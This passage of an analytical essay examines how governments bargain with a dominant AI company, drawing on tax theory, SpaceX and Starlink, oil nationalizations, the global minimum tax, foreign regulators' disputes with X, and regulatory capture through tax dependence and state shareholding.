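Lindblom's argument was about an economy with thousands of separate investors. In a dominant AI company, a single board would decide how much to invest. If the board canceled half the company's data centers after a tax increase, everyone would know who was responsible, and the government could negotiate with the board or try to replace it. A government can't do that with thousands of investors who have each made a small decision.

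A single dominant company can stay inactive in a crisis more easily than an industry of several companies can. Woll (2016) found that the financial industry was most powerful during the bank rescues when it stayed collectively inactive and left governments to stabilize the economy. This works only if no bank offers to help, which a bank might do in return for better treatment. A dominant company has no comparable competitor that could make such an offer.

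### Taxes that don't reduce investment

Lindblom's argument seems to imply that a government can't take much from the owners of capital without losing their investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested this claim with a formal model and found it false in one important sense. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued investment.

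The result depends on taxing only the profit that owners don't invest. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can earn 10% a year by investing it. If the tax on profit taken out of the business is 40%, the owner can keep $60 now, or invest the $100 and keep $66 of the resulting $110 next year. If the tax is 80%, the choice is between $20 now and $22 next year. The owner is much poorer under the higher tax, but waiting a year still earns 10%, so investing is just as attractive. The government can give the extra revenue to wage earners.

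For the same reason, a profits tax with immediate deduction doesn't discourage worthwhile investment. The economist E. Cary Brown first analyzed such a tax in 1948. Sinn (1989) shows why the rate has to stay constant and examines what happens when people expect it to change.

Lindblom's argument regains force when owners expect a tax to rise. Suppose the tax on profits taken out of a company is 40% this year, but owners expect it to be 80% next year. They can take out $100 now and keep $60, or invest it at a 10% return and keep $22 next year. The investment would have to triple in value within a year to match taking the money out today. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore conclude that a tax that does no harm once it is in place can reduce investment while owners are waiting for it. A party that campaigns on such a tax, wins an election and then spends a year passing it might face a slump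 before the tax raises any money.

*Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) finds that stable taxes on uninvested profits still leave investment unchanged when capital can move between countries. Mobility adds a constraint only when investors expect taxes to rise.

The model has several assumptions that might not fit a dominant AI company:

- Owners invest because they want to consume more later. A founder who wants to build superintelligence, or to be powerful, may never take much money out, so the tax would collect little.
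- Owners believe that the rate will last. A government that had just raised it to 80% might struggle to convince them that it wouldn't go to 90%.
- Owners respond by changing how much they invest. They don't threaten to switch off a service that the government needs.
- The government can tell investment from consumption and collect what it is owed.

The third assumption matters most here. Przeworski and Wallerstein give good reasons to think a government could tax a rich company without stopping its investment, but the punishment in the bargaining model is the loss of a service rather than the loss of investment.

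Historical evidence suggests that the fear of losing investment influences governments, but not overwhelmingly. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Governments tended to cut corporate taxes when business investment was low, especially during economic crises, but the effect was small and they still had choices.

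*Political Choice and the Multiple "Logics" of Capital* (Block 1986) discusses a more dramatic case, France. President François Mitterrand's Socialist government came to power in 1981, increased wages and public spending, and nationalized large industrial groups and most of the banks. Money left the country, the government devalued the franc three times, and in March 1983 it turned to austerity. Market pressure made Mitterrand give up his spending plans, but not the companies he had nationalized. A conservative government started selling them in 1986, after winning an election.

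### The government's own work

Government offices seem to use AI a lot but not yet depend on it much. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in September 2025, Dean Ball said that every young government staffer he knew took advice from AI models. Many used personal accounts, partly because public-records laws might let anyone who asked see their conversations. Some used the models to draft laws and executive orders. While writing the AI Action Plan, Ball himself would ask a model to list every legal power the government had on some issue.

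An AI model that an agency has built into its own systems, such as one that checks benefit claims, is much harder to replace than a staffer's personal chatbot, which can be switched in minutes. Ball said that privacy rules, procurement rules and rigid budgets make agencies slow to adopt AI. An agency that has cut staff, for example, often can't spend the savings on AI, because the money for software is in a separate budget. The same rules would also slow down an agency that had to replace its AI supplier in a hurry.

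The six-month phase-out in Trump's February order gives a rough idea of how long switching takes when good alternatives exist. Six months is also the break-even point in the bargaining model, though the Pentagon's actual losses were presumably far below $50 billion a month.

### The military's dependence and SpaceX

The armed forces may need longer than other customers to switch suppliers, since they have to vet a new one before trusting it with secrets. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. Ball worried in 2025 that the military was adopting AI too slowly and trying to fit consumer products to military uses. Rockets and satellites provide the best evidence of what happens when a military relies on one company.

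SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had about $22 billion in federal contracts in June 2025, according to Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*. Its Dragon capsule was the only American spacecraft that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station. The company was also building a network of hundreds of spy satellites for an intelligence agency.

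Musk had been one of Trump's closest allies, but he left his government job at the end of May and then called the president's budget bill "a disgusting abomination", according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*. On June 5 Trump suggested canceling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

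The administration then checked whether it could carry out its threat. On June 9 an official asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" listing the value of each SpaceX contract and whether a competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. One person familiar with the review told Reuters it was "for political ammunition". The officials concluded that most of the contracts were essential to the Pentagon and NASA, as Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) also reported.

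The government did have other rocket companies, and in April 2025 it had awarded $13.5 billion in launch contracts to SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin. But SpaceX expected to fly the vast majority of the first year's missions because it launched so much more often, according to Fidelity's *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts*. According to Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump-Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025), losing SpaceX wouldn't quite have grounded the Space Force, but the company's Falcon rockets carried the most critical military satellites. Having rivals doesn't shorten replacement time very much if they can't expand quickly.

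The review is good evidence that dependence on a company can keep a government from punishing it, with some reservations. The Journal relied on unnamed officials. Trump and Musk made up later that year, so the government may also have lost interest in punishing him. Canceling contracts was also an unusually bad way to punish SpaceX, because the government would have cut off its own supply. It could have taxed or fined the company without losing any launches.

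Musk also backed down from his threat to decommission Dragon. Carrying it out would have put a NASA contract worth about $5 billion at risk and given the government a strong reason to act against him. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that the episode raised broader concerns about depending on one person for important national security services. In this case, each side found that carrying out its threat would do it too much harm.

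### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine has depended on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since shortly after the Russian invasion of February 2022. Ukrainian troops use it to communicate, direct artillery and fly drones where Russian attacks have destroyed or jammed other networks. In September 2022 the government asked Elon Musk to switch on coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

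In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but that he would never do so. Poland's foreign minister replied that his country was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Replacing Starlink would have been difficult, because Ukraine had roughly 50,000 of its terminals that spring and fewer than 1,000 from the European company Eutelsat. The European Union also recommended in March that it develop its own providers, according to Semafor.

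Musk's refusal over Crimea shows that one executive can limit what an army does during a war. But Ukraine had no way to compel an American company, whereas the US government could have prosecuted Musk or given SpaceX binding orders. Starlink is therefore better evidence about a foreign state's weakness than about a host state's. Both kinds of state depend on Starlink partly because building thousands of satellites takes years, but an army could replace an AI model quickly if an equally good one was already running on computers it trusted.

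### Dependence as a reason to take control

A government also has a stronger motive to take control of a company it cannot do without. If one company can stop the hospitals or the air force from working, leaving it alone is dangerous too. On the day Trump and Musk fell out, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, called for the government to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act. The Act doesn't give the president that power, but Bannon wanted to use it because of SpaceX's importance.

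The bargaining model can include this motive. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance each year that the company will withhold its service for twelve months, which would cost $600 billion. The expected loss is $120 billion a year, so taking control would be worth another $360 billion if it removed that risk for three years. Added to the original $300 billion, this brings the total gain to $660 billion, more than the $600 billion cost of a fight. The government's dependence on the company, which earlier made it back down, can therefore also lead it to act if it distrusts the company enough and expects control to keep the service running.

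Governments have often responded to dependence on a company by trying to control it without stopping its work. In 1914, as its navy switched from coal to oil, the British government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, to secure the navy's supply. Wilson took over the railroads in 1917 and Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 because the United States needed them in wartime.

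American electricity and water companies are a peacetime example. They often have local monopolies, and customers can't go a day without their service. State governments responded by setting the companies' prices and requiring them to serve everyone in their area, and a utility generally can't abandon its customers without permission. This leaves the company in private hands but removes its best threat, which is to stop service. A similar duty on a dominant AI company would be useful for existing models but harder to enforce for future ones, since deliberately slow research is hard to detect.

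A government can also prepare for a dispute by funding a second supplier. If it spent $100 billion on this and cut replacement time from twelve months to three, a dispute would cost $150 billion and the government would still gain $50 billion overall. But it has to spend the money before the dispute starts, when voters may see little reason for it.

### Ball's $50 trillion company

Ball told Wiblin that if OpenAI reached a market value of something like $50 trillion, it would be "a really big problem for us". If it were valued at 20 times its annual profit, the company would earn $2.5 trillion a year, about half of what the US government collects. A 10% fall in its share price would wipe out $5 trillion, much of it probably from people's retirement savings. The prospect of that loss could make a president hesitate to threaten the company, even without any fear of losing its service.

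Ball compared this to South Korea, where a few dozen families control the conglomerates known as chaebol. He said from memory that the chaebol accounted for around 60% of GDP. Estimates like this usually compare sales with GDP, which exaggerates the companies' share, but the chaebol are certainly important enough to affect how the state treats them. Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung, the country's largest company, went to prison for bribing a former president. In August 2022 the government pardoned him, saying that the country needed his help to overcome an economic crisis.

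Ball's preferred counterweight is open-source AI, which anyone can run without the developer's permission. In the bargaining model, an open model that could do 80% of the dominant company's work would cut the monthly loss to $10 billion. Even a twelve-month fight would then cost only $120 billion, and the government could carry out its threat even if it had no rival company to turn to. But Ball isn't certain that open-source AI is a good idea, and he struggles to see how anyone would make money by training a $10 billion model and giving it away.

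## Moving out of reach, and the limits on foreign governments

Even if a government had a good substitute for a dominant AI company's services, what it wanted to tax or seize might have left the country. An AI company can move some of its parts abroad in minutes but can't move others at all.

### What can leave and what can't

A model's weights are the easiest part of an AI company to move. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in about 13 minutes. The host state can make this a crime. If the United States put weights on its list of controlled exports, a manager who deliberately sent them abroad without a license could go to prison, but prosecutors couldn't get the file back. However, the host state can still seize a working model as long as the company runs it at home, because sending a copy abroad leaves the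 original in place.

A company can shift profits abroad without moving any staff. It can transfer its patents and the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay that subsidiary royalties, so the profits appear there. Tax authorities require the company and its subsidiary to use the prices that unrelated companies would have agreed on, but those prices are hard to estimate when the model is unique.

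Moving the parent company is harder. Under a 2004 law, the United States keeps taxing a company as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of the new foreign parent and the group does little business in the new country. At its early-December value, Anthropic would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $550 billion to get below 80%, and only a handful of foreign companies are that large.

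Researchers can emigrate, though family ties and visa requirements can make it difficult. A democracy can't normally stop them from leaving, but it can limit the work they do abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping China make advanced chips without a license, and many American engineers in China stopped work.

China has gone further with Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials reviewed the sale, reportedly kept two of the founders from leaving China during the review, and ordered the companies to undo it in April 2026. A host state can therefore keep some power over a company that has left, if the founders return to visit.

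Data centers are very hard to move. A company could ship its chips abroad, but a rack of the newest ones weighs more than a ton, a large site has thousands of racks, and the United States requires a license to export the chips to many countries. The company would also need a site with enough electricity to run them, and building a new power supply on that scale can take years. This limits what the company gains by moving everything else, because model weights are useless without compute.

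### Before and after the data center is built

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a company loses bargaining power once it has built something it can't move, which he called the obsolescing bargain. He was writing about multinationals that invested abroad, often in mines and oil fields, so the governments in his account are foreign to the company. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before the company invests, it can choose among several countries, so they compete by offering generous terms. Once it has dug a mine, the government can use the mine as leverage. Local businesses also learn the trade, so the country needs the company less. The government then raises taxes or adds conditions, and may eventually take the mine.

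Suppose a data center costs $40 billion to build and earns $50 billion over five years, after running costs. Leaving interest aside, the company won't build it if it expects to pay more than $10 billion in tax over that time. Once the center opens, the company has already spent the $40 billion, so it does better to keep running the center even if the government takes almost all of the $50 billion. If the company could ship the chips out of the country and sell them for $20 billion, it would leave once the tax passed $30 billion.

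A government that did this would probably not get a second data center, and the chips in the first would be out of date in a few years. An AI company is therefore in a better position than a mine owner, because the country keeps needing the company's next chips and next model. Manufacturers were in a similar position. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. It found that bargaining power explained the terms the manufacturers got, but that those terms didn't inherently shift in the host government's favor over time, as they did in mining and oil.

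The order can also be reversed. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government was strongest at the start because the companies wanted to sell to Mexicans. The companies gained power once they had become part of the local economy. A country that offers an AI company millions of customers is more like Mexico, while one that offers cheap electricity is more like a country with a copper mine.

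Allies can also protect a company. Chile nationalized the mines of two American copper companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. According to a study that Eden and colleagues cite, Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. Bostrom's plan to sell shares around the world relies on the same kind of protection.

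### When governments took the oil

Oil companies are the best-studied case of governments seizing assets that can't move. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) examined nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found them more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The result held when they compared each country with itself at different times, so it doesn't just reflect lasting differences between countries. An earlier version of the work, which they described on the research site VoxEU, covered 73 nationalizations up to 2002.

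Governments seized oil even though private companies usually produced it more efficiently and could have been left in place and taxed more heavily whenever the price rose. One possible explanation is that no outsider enforces a contract between a company and a government. The government keeps its promise only as long as it expects to gain more from future production than from seizing the oil now, and when the price is high enough, it expects to gain more from seizure.

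Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. He counted a nationalization when a government set up an oil company and held a majority stake in it. A country's estimated chance of nationalizing in a given year rose from about 1% at normal oil prices to about 4% when prices were extremely high. The chance was 3% in a full autocracy and less than 1% in a full democracy, though the evidence for this difference was weaker. Nationalizations also came in waves, probably because the first countries to act reduced the risk of retaliation for the rest.

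A sense of unfairness may also have mattered. Mahdavi compares Iran, where Britain took more of the oil profits than Iran did, with Saudi Arabia, which split them almost equally with the United States. Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, when prices were low, while Saudi Arabia waited until 1974.

By analogy, a government would be most tempted to seize an AI company's data centers when AI was most profitable, especially if voters thought foreigners were getting the profits. But it would gain less than it would from seizing an oil field of the same value, because oil stays in the ground for decades and a government can hire another company to pump it. Most of these governments were also taking property from foreigners, so their actions are weaker evidence of what a host state would do to its own largest company.

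### How mobility limits a tax

Economists have a simple formula for what mobility costs a tax authority. Suppose a company would report profits of B in a country with no tax, and reports B × (1 − t)^e when the tax rate is t. The number e measures how easily the profits get away. If e is 3, a 1% fall in the share of its profits that the company can keep drives away about 3% of the profits. The government's revenue is

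R = t × B × (1 − t)^e

A higher rate raises more from each dollar that stays but drives other dollars out. The two effects cancel when 1 − t = e × t, so revenue peaks at

t = 1/(1 + e)

The table assumes that the company would report $100 billion if there were no tax.

| e | Rate that raises the most | Revenue at that rate | Revenue at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | $53.5 billion | $19.8 billion |
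| 1 | 50% | $25 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 3 | 25% | $10.5 billion | $10.4 billion |

If profits are very mobile, the current US rate of 21% already raises almost as much as any rate could, and a rate of 50% would bring in only $6.3 billion. If profits are hard to move, the government could more than double its revenue by raising the rate to 80%. The rate that raises the most revenue isn't necessarily the best one, because the formula measures only the government's revenue, not what everyone else loses when a company invests less.

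Governments can change e by taxing something else. A company can book its profits in Bermuda, but it can't move its American customers there, so a tax on its sales to them is much harder to escape. Governments can also make sure the profits are taxable wherever the company books them.

### The global minimum tax

The second method is the idea behind the global minimum tax, which countries negotiated through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains the rules. They apply to multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year and aim to make each group pay at least 15% in every country where it operates. Suppose a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. It is $100 million short of the minimum, and three kinds of government can collect the difference:

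1. The country where the group earned the profits can collect it first.
2. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

Since January 2026, groups with an American parent have been able to opt out of the second and third of these charges. The 147 countries and jurisdictions behind the agreement (OECD, 2025) exempted American groups because the United States already taxes their domestic and foreign profits under its own minimum rules. No other country has qualified so far, and Mayer Brown thinks the United States will stay qualified only if Congress keeps a minimum tax like today's and doesn't cut the ordinary rate much.

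The country where an American AI company books its profits can still tax them at the full 15%, but if it charges less, no other foreign government can collect the difference. Some tax havens have decided to collect the tax themselves. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, according to a Financial Times report that Speck (2026) discusses in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* Speck asks whether countries will now compete for multinationals in other ways, such as with tax incentives.

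Without a minimum tax, a company would save 21 cents on each dollar of profit it moved from the United States to a country with no tax. If the haven charges 15%, the company saves only 6 cents. Even if the haven charges nothing, the company saves only about 8 cents, because the United States taxes its companies' foreign profits at about 12.6%. These rules therefore lower e, and they work against an American company mostly because its host state wants them to.

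The exemption also gives an American company a reason to keep its parent company in the United States, because a parent that moved abroad would normally come under the full international rules. Mayer Brown suggests that some foreign groups might even move their parent companies to the United States.

### A company that earns its money elsewhere

A company can escape some pressure from its host state without moving, if that state isn't its main market. Culpepper and Reinke found that HSBC could refuse Britain's rescue money in 2008 because it earned most of its profits abroad.

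Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion a year in profit, and its home government threatens to close the home market unless it agrees to a demand that would cost it $30 billion a year. The company will obey if 80% of its profits come from that market, because refusing would cost it $80 billion a year. If the share is only 20%, refusing would cost it $20 billion a year, which is less than the cost of obeying.

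HSBC could also threaten to leave altogether. In April 2015 it began reviewing whether to move its headquarters out of London, after complaining about a British levy on banks' worldwide balance sheets. That July the government announced that it would cut the levy and, from 2021, stop applying it to British banks' foreign balance sheets. HSBC decided in February 2016 to stay. Other banks had lobbied against the levy too, so HSBC's review may not have been decisive.

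An AI company with the same share of foreign customers as HSBC would have less bargaining power. HSBC's Asian profits came from branches in Asia, which British officers couldn't close. An AI company often serves foreign customers from data centers in its host state, and that state can cut off their access, as the US government showed with its June 2026 order against Anthropic. To have as much bargaining power as HSBC, an AI company would need data centers abroad as well as customers.

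### Spreading data centers over several countries

Bostrom recommends spreading data centers over several countries to make seizure harder. Suppose a company divides them equally among five countries, and each country has a 4% chance of seizing its share in any given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 18%, but each seizure would take only a fifth of the company's computing power. On average, the company still loses 4% of its computing power a year, the same as if all its data centers were in one such country. Spreading them out protects the company against losing everything at once, but less so if seizures come in waves, as Mahdavi found for oil.

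This protection requires the company to keep spare chips that stand idle in normal times, because if it loses one site in five, the other four each have to do 25% more work. Training a frontier model would also be harder with the chips on different continents.

Spreading data centers across other countries protects a company much less from its home government. If the people who control a data center in Norway live in California, the United States can act against them without sending anyone to Norway. A 2018 law already requires American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when investigators have a valid warrant. Congress could similarly require a company to shut down a foreign data center or give the government access to it, and a judge could jail managers who refused.

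To get around this, the company would have to move those managers abroad and find a government willing to protect them. That government would then have the data centers, the managers and the power supply on its territory. Unless the new host government was very weak, the company would have exchanged one host state for another.

### Data centers in orbit

A company might instead try to leave every state's territory. The Federal Communications Commission has authorized SpaceX to put up to a million data-center satellites into orbit, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040.

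National law still applies in orbit. *In orbit*, published by the International Bar Association, explains that Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves jurisdiction and control over a satellite with the state that registered it. States must also authorize and supervise what private companies do in space, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. A SpaceX satellite registered in the United States is therefore under American jurisdiction wherever it flies.

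Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* compares this to the rule that a ship in international waters is under the laws of the country whose flag it flies. The article recommends that regulators state explicitly that the rule covers the data and software on board, and that they treat an American satellite as American soil for export controls.

Shipping companies often register their ships in lenient countries such as Liberia or Panama, and an AI company might try the same with its satellites. But only a state that took part in a satellite's launch, for example by arranging it or providing the site, can register the satellite. An American company also needs a US license to launch a rocket, even from abroad.

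A government's strongest hold over an orbital data center is probably its power to block replacement satellites. Starlink satellites last about five years. If data-center satellites lasted as long, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year, or almost 550 a day, to keep a million in orbit. A government that stopped the launches would shrink the network by about a fifth each year. It could also close the ground stations or arrest the people who send the commands, and either would work much sooner.

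Satellites would be more useful against foreign states, which can't send police to them or cut their power. A foreign state could still ban the equipment on the ground and stop its residents from paying for the service. All this assumes the satellites work. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) points to doubts about whether anyone can cool large data centers in space, where there is no air to carry the heat away.

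### What a foreign state can reach

American courts generally won't enforce another country's taxes or fines. A foreign state that wants money from an American company therefore has to collect it within its own borders, from a local subsidiary's bank accounts or from local customers' payments to the company. It can also arrest local staff, seize local data centers or block the company's products.

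Brazil used several of these powers against X, Musk's social network, in 2024. X closed its Brazilian office that August rather than obey orders from a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, to block accounts he accused of spreading disinformation. On August 30 Moraes suspended X throughout the country. Anyone who used a virtual private network to reach X risked a fine of about $9,000 a day.

X had few assets left in Brazil, but Musk's Starlink still had customers and bank accounts there. Moraes froze Starlink's bank accounts, and in September he had about $3 million transferred from X and Starlink to the treasury to cover X's fines. By early October X had blocked the user accounts Moraes had ordered blocked, appointed a legal representative and paid about $5 million in further fines. On October 8 Moraes lifted the suspension, which had lasted less than six weeks.

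Canada tried to tax American technology companies and gave up before collecting the first payment. Its digital services tax was set at 3% of large companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the Parliamentary Budget Officer expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The first payments were due on June 30, 2025. On June 27 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced it would repeal the tax.

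The companies' host state, the United States, had forced Canada to back down on their behalf. Canada sells about three quarters of its exports to the United States, worth nearly C$600 billion a year. Losing 1% of those sales would cost it about C$6 billion a year, four times what the tax would have raised. During the same few days, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to the exemption from the global minimum tax, after Congress considered retaliatory taxes on foreign companies.

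When Brazil succeeded in 2024, Joe Biden was the US president, and his administration didn't threaten Brazil with tariffs over X. In July 2025 Trump added 40 percentage points to the tariff on many Brazilian goods and imposed sanctions on Moraes. His reasons included Brazil's orders to American social media companies and its prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil sent only about an eighth of its exports to the United States and didn't give in. Its Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September, and the United States lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December. A host state can therefore best protect a company from countries that depend on the host's market.

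### Foreign states and AI companies in 2026

The clearest case so far involved xAI, which had bought X in 2025. In January 2026 people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days. xAI restricted the feature, and both countries had restored access by early February.

Neither country had to seize anything to block Grok, and the block caused little disruption because people could use ChatGPT or Gemini instead. Blocking a dominant company would be far more disruptive. Most foreign states would also be in a weaker position than the host state in such a dispute, because they couldn't take over the data centers or order the company's engineers to keep the service running.

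The European Union is a larger market than Indonesia or Malaysia, but it also has to consider how the US government will respond. In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million for breaking its rules on online platforms. The US government responded by barring Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed those rules, and four campaigners from entering the country. European investigations continued, and in February 2026 French police searched X's Paris office in an inquiry that also covered Grok.

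Foreign states could do more together, because a company can give up one market much more easily than thirty. In the fall of 2026, countries asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. But the history of the minimum tax suggests that the United States would demand an exemption for its own companies.

This protection also gives the host state leverage over the company. An American AI company that sells worldwide needs its government to oppose foreign taxes and fines, and the government can withdraw that support without passing a law or going to court. If the company moved its headquarters abroad, it would lose its claim to that support and might itself face American tariffs and export controls.

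## When the state no longer wants to act

The US government already protects American AI companies from foreign taxes, and it might come to protect a dominant one from US taxes too. This kind of capture differs from what happened with SpaceX in 2025, when Trump's officials wanted to punish the company but found that doing so would hurt them too much. Captured officials would leave a company alone even if acting against it did the public no harm.

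Lobbying and campaign money are the familiar ways for a company to capture a government. But officials who personally accept nothing from a company can still come to share its interests if its taxes fund their budget, if the government owns shares in it, or if they rely on its AI to understand what is going on.

### Living on the company's taxes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) points out that most states rely on their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. The resource curse weakens that reason in oil states, and it could do the same in a state funded mainly by taxes from AI.

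The paper *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use by the token, and should pass these taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But it overstates how badly oil states treat people when it describes most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. Norway also has a lot of oil and has remained a democracy. The political damage seems to depend less on how much oil a country has than on how much of the state's income comes from it.

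American states have shown that a government can come to depend on an industry it has sued. In 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against four tobacco companies in return for yearly payments worth about $206 billion through 2025. Philip Morris paid a little more than half. In March 2003, an Illinois judge ordered the company to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. Philip Morris warned that it might then miss a $2.5 billion payment to the states. California alone stood to lose $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*.

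The attorneys general of 37 states asked Byron to set a bond that wouldn't endanger their payments. Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, said in a statement from her office that she was acting "not to bail out big tobacco" but to protect taxpayers. Byron halved the bond in April and restored it to $12 billion in August, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Judge Reinstates $12 Billion Bond for Philip Morris Appeal*. The Illinois Supreme Court later reinstated the lower bond, and in 2005 it threw out the verdict on other grounds.

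Gregoire may well have been sincere. She had a reason to help Philip Morris whether or not she liked the company, because her state's health programs depended on it staying solvent. But the states didn't become lenient toward smoking in general, and many raised their cigarette taxes in the same years.

California now depends on AI in a similar way, mainly through income taxes that rise with the stock market. Its Legislative Analyst's Office expects a $2 billion deficit by the end of fiscal year 2027–28 if the market merely slows next year, according to Yu (2026), *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*. If the market crashes, the gap could reach $35 billion a year by 2028–29. Governor Gavin Newsom had relied on the extra revenue to delay cuts to health care, although the office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) had warned against counting on the boom to last.

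A governor who wants to keep clinics open therefore has a reason not to frighten AI investors. But so far, dependence on AI money hasn't stopped California from regulating AI or taxing the rich. Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, but in 2025 he signed a milder one that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2026, Californians voted to make a tax on top earners permanent.

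Alaska, which has no state income tax, has depended on oil for much longer. Its legislature raised oil taxes in 2007 and cut them in 2013, and in 2020 voters rejected an increase by 58% to 42%. The oil companies spent heavily on that campaign, so it's hard to say how much the state's dependence mattered to the result.

A government that depends on a company's profits wants the profits to continue, but it may not care who owns the company. Many of the governments in Mahdavi's study of oil depended on the industry and nationalized it anyway. Officials who depended on a dominant AI company would probably be reluctant to halt a dangerous model or break the company up, since either could reduce its profits. But they might be willing to raise its taxes or take it over if they expected the profits to continue.

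### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns shares in a company has more to lose from a fall in its profits than one that only taxes them. Suppose a safety rule would reduce a dominant company's profit by $20 billion a year, and the government taxes profits at 21%. The government would lose $4.2 billion a year in tax whether or not it owned shares, but as a shareholder it would also lose part of the remaining $15.8 billion.

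| Government's stake | Lost tax | Lost share of after-tax profit | Total loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.2 billion | $0 | $4.2 billion |
| 10% | $4.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 50% | $4.2 billion | $7.9 billion | $12.1 billion |

If the rule saved the government $10 billion a year by preventing accidents, the government would gain money overall with no shares or a 10% stake, but with half the shares it would lose $2.1 billion a year. The rule might also save other people far more than that, but those savings wouldn't appear in the government's accounts. If investors valued the company at 20 times its after-tax profit, the government's half would immediately lose $158 billion in value.

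Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial-data company Bloomberg and a former mayor of New York, made a similar objection to the 2026 share proposals. He argued that a stake would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor with an incentive to seek profit, according to *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’* (Roytburg, 2026). *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) raises the suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic might welcome a state fund as insurance against regulation and foreign competition.

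Officials have already mentioned such favors while asking for shares. In August 2025, before the government took its stake in Intel, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned the company not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers, according to court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). A customer that needs an export license from the same department might feel some pressure to buy Intel's chips. Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms. The Pentagon has since set up a unit to make deals worth up to $200 billion (Taylor-Kale, 2026, *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*), so more companies may receive offers like this.

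The best statistical evidence on regulators and public ownership comes from the enforcement of American pollution and drinking water laws. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same laws. They expected regulators to be more lenient with public facilities, because a fine takes money from the public that the regulator serves, and because public bodies have political allies who can overturn a penalty. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, for example, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

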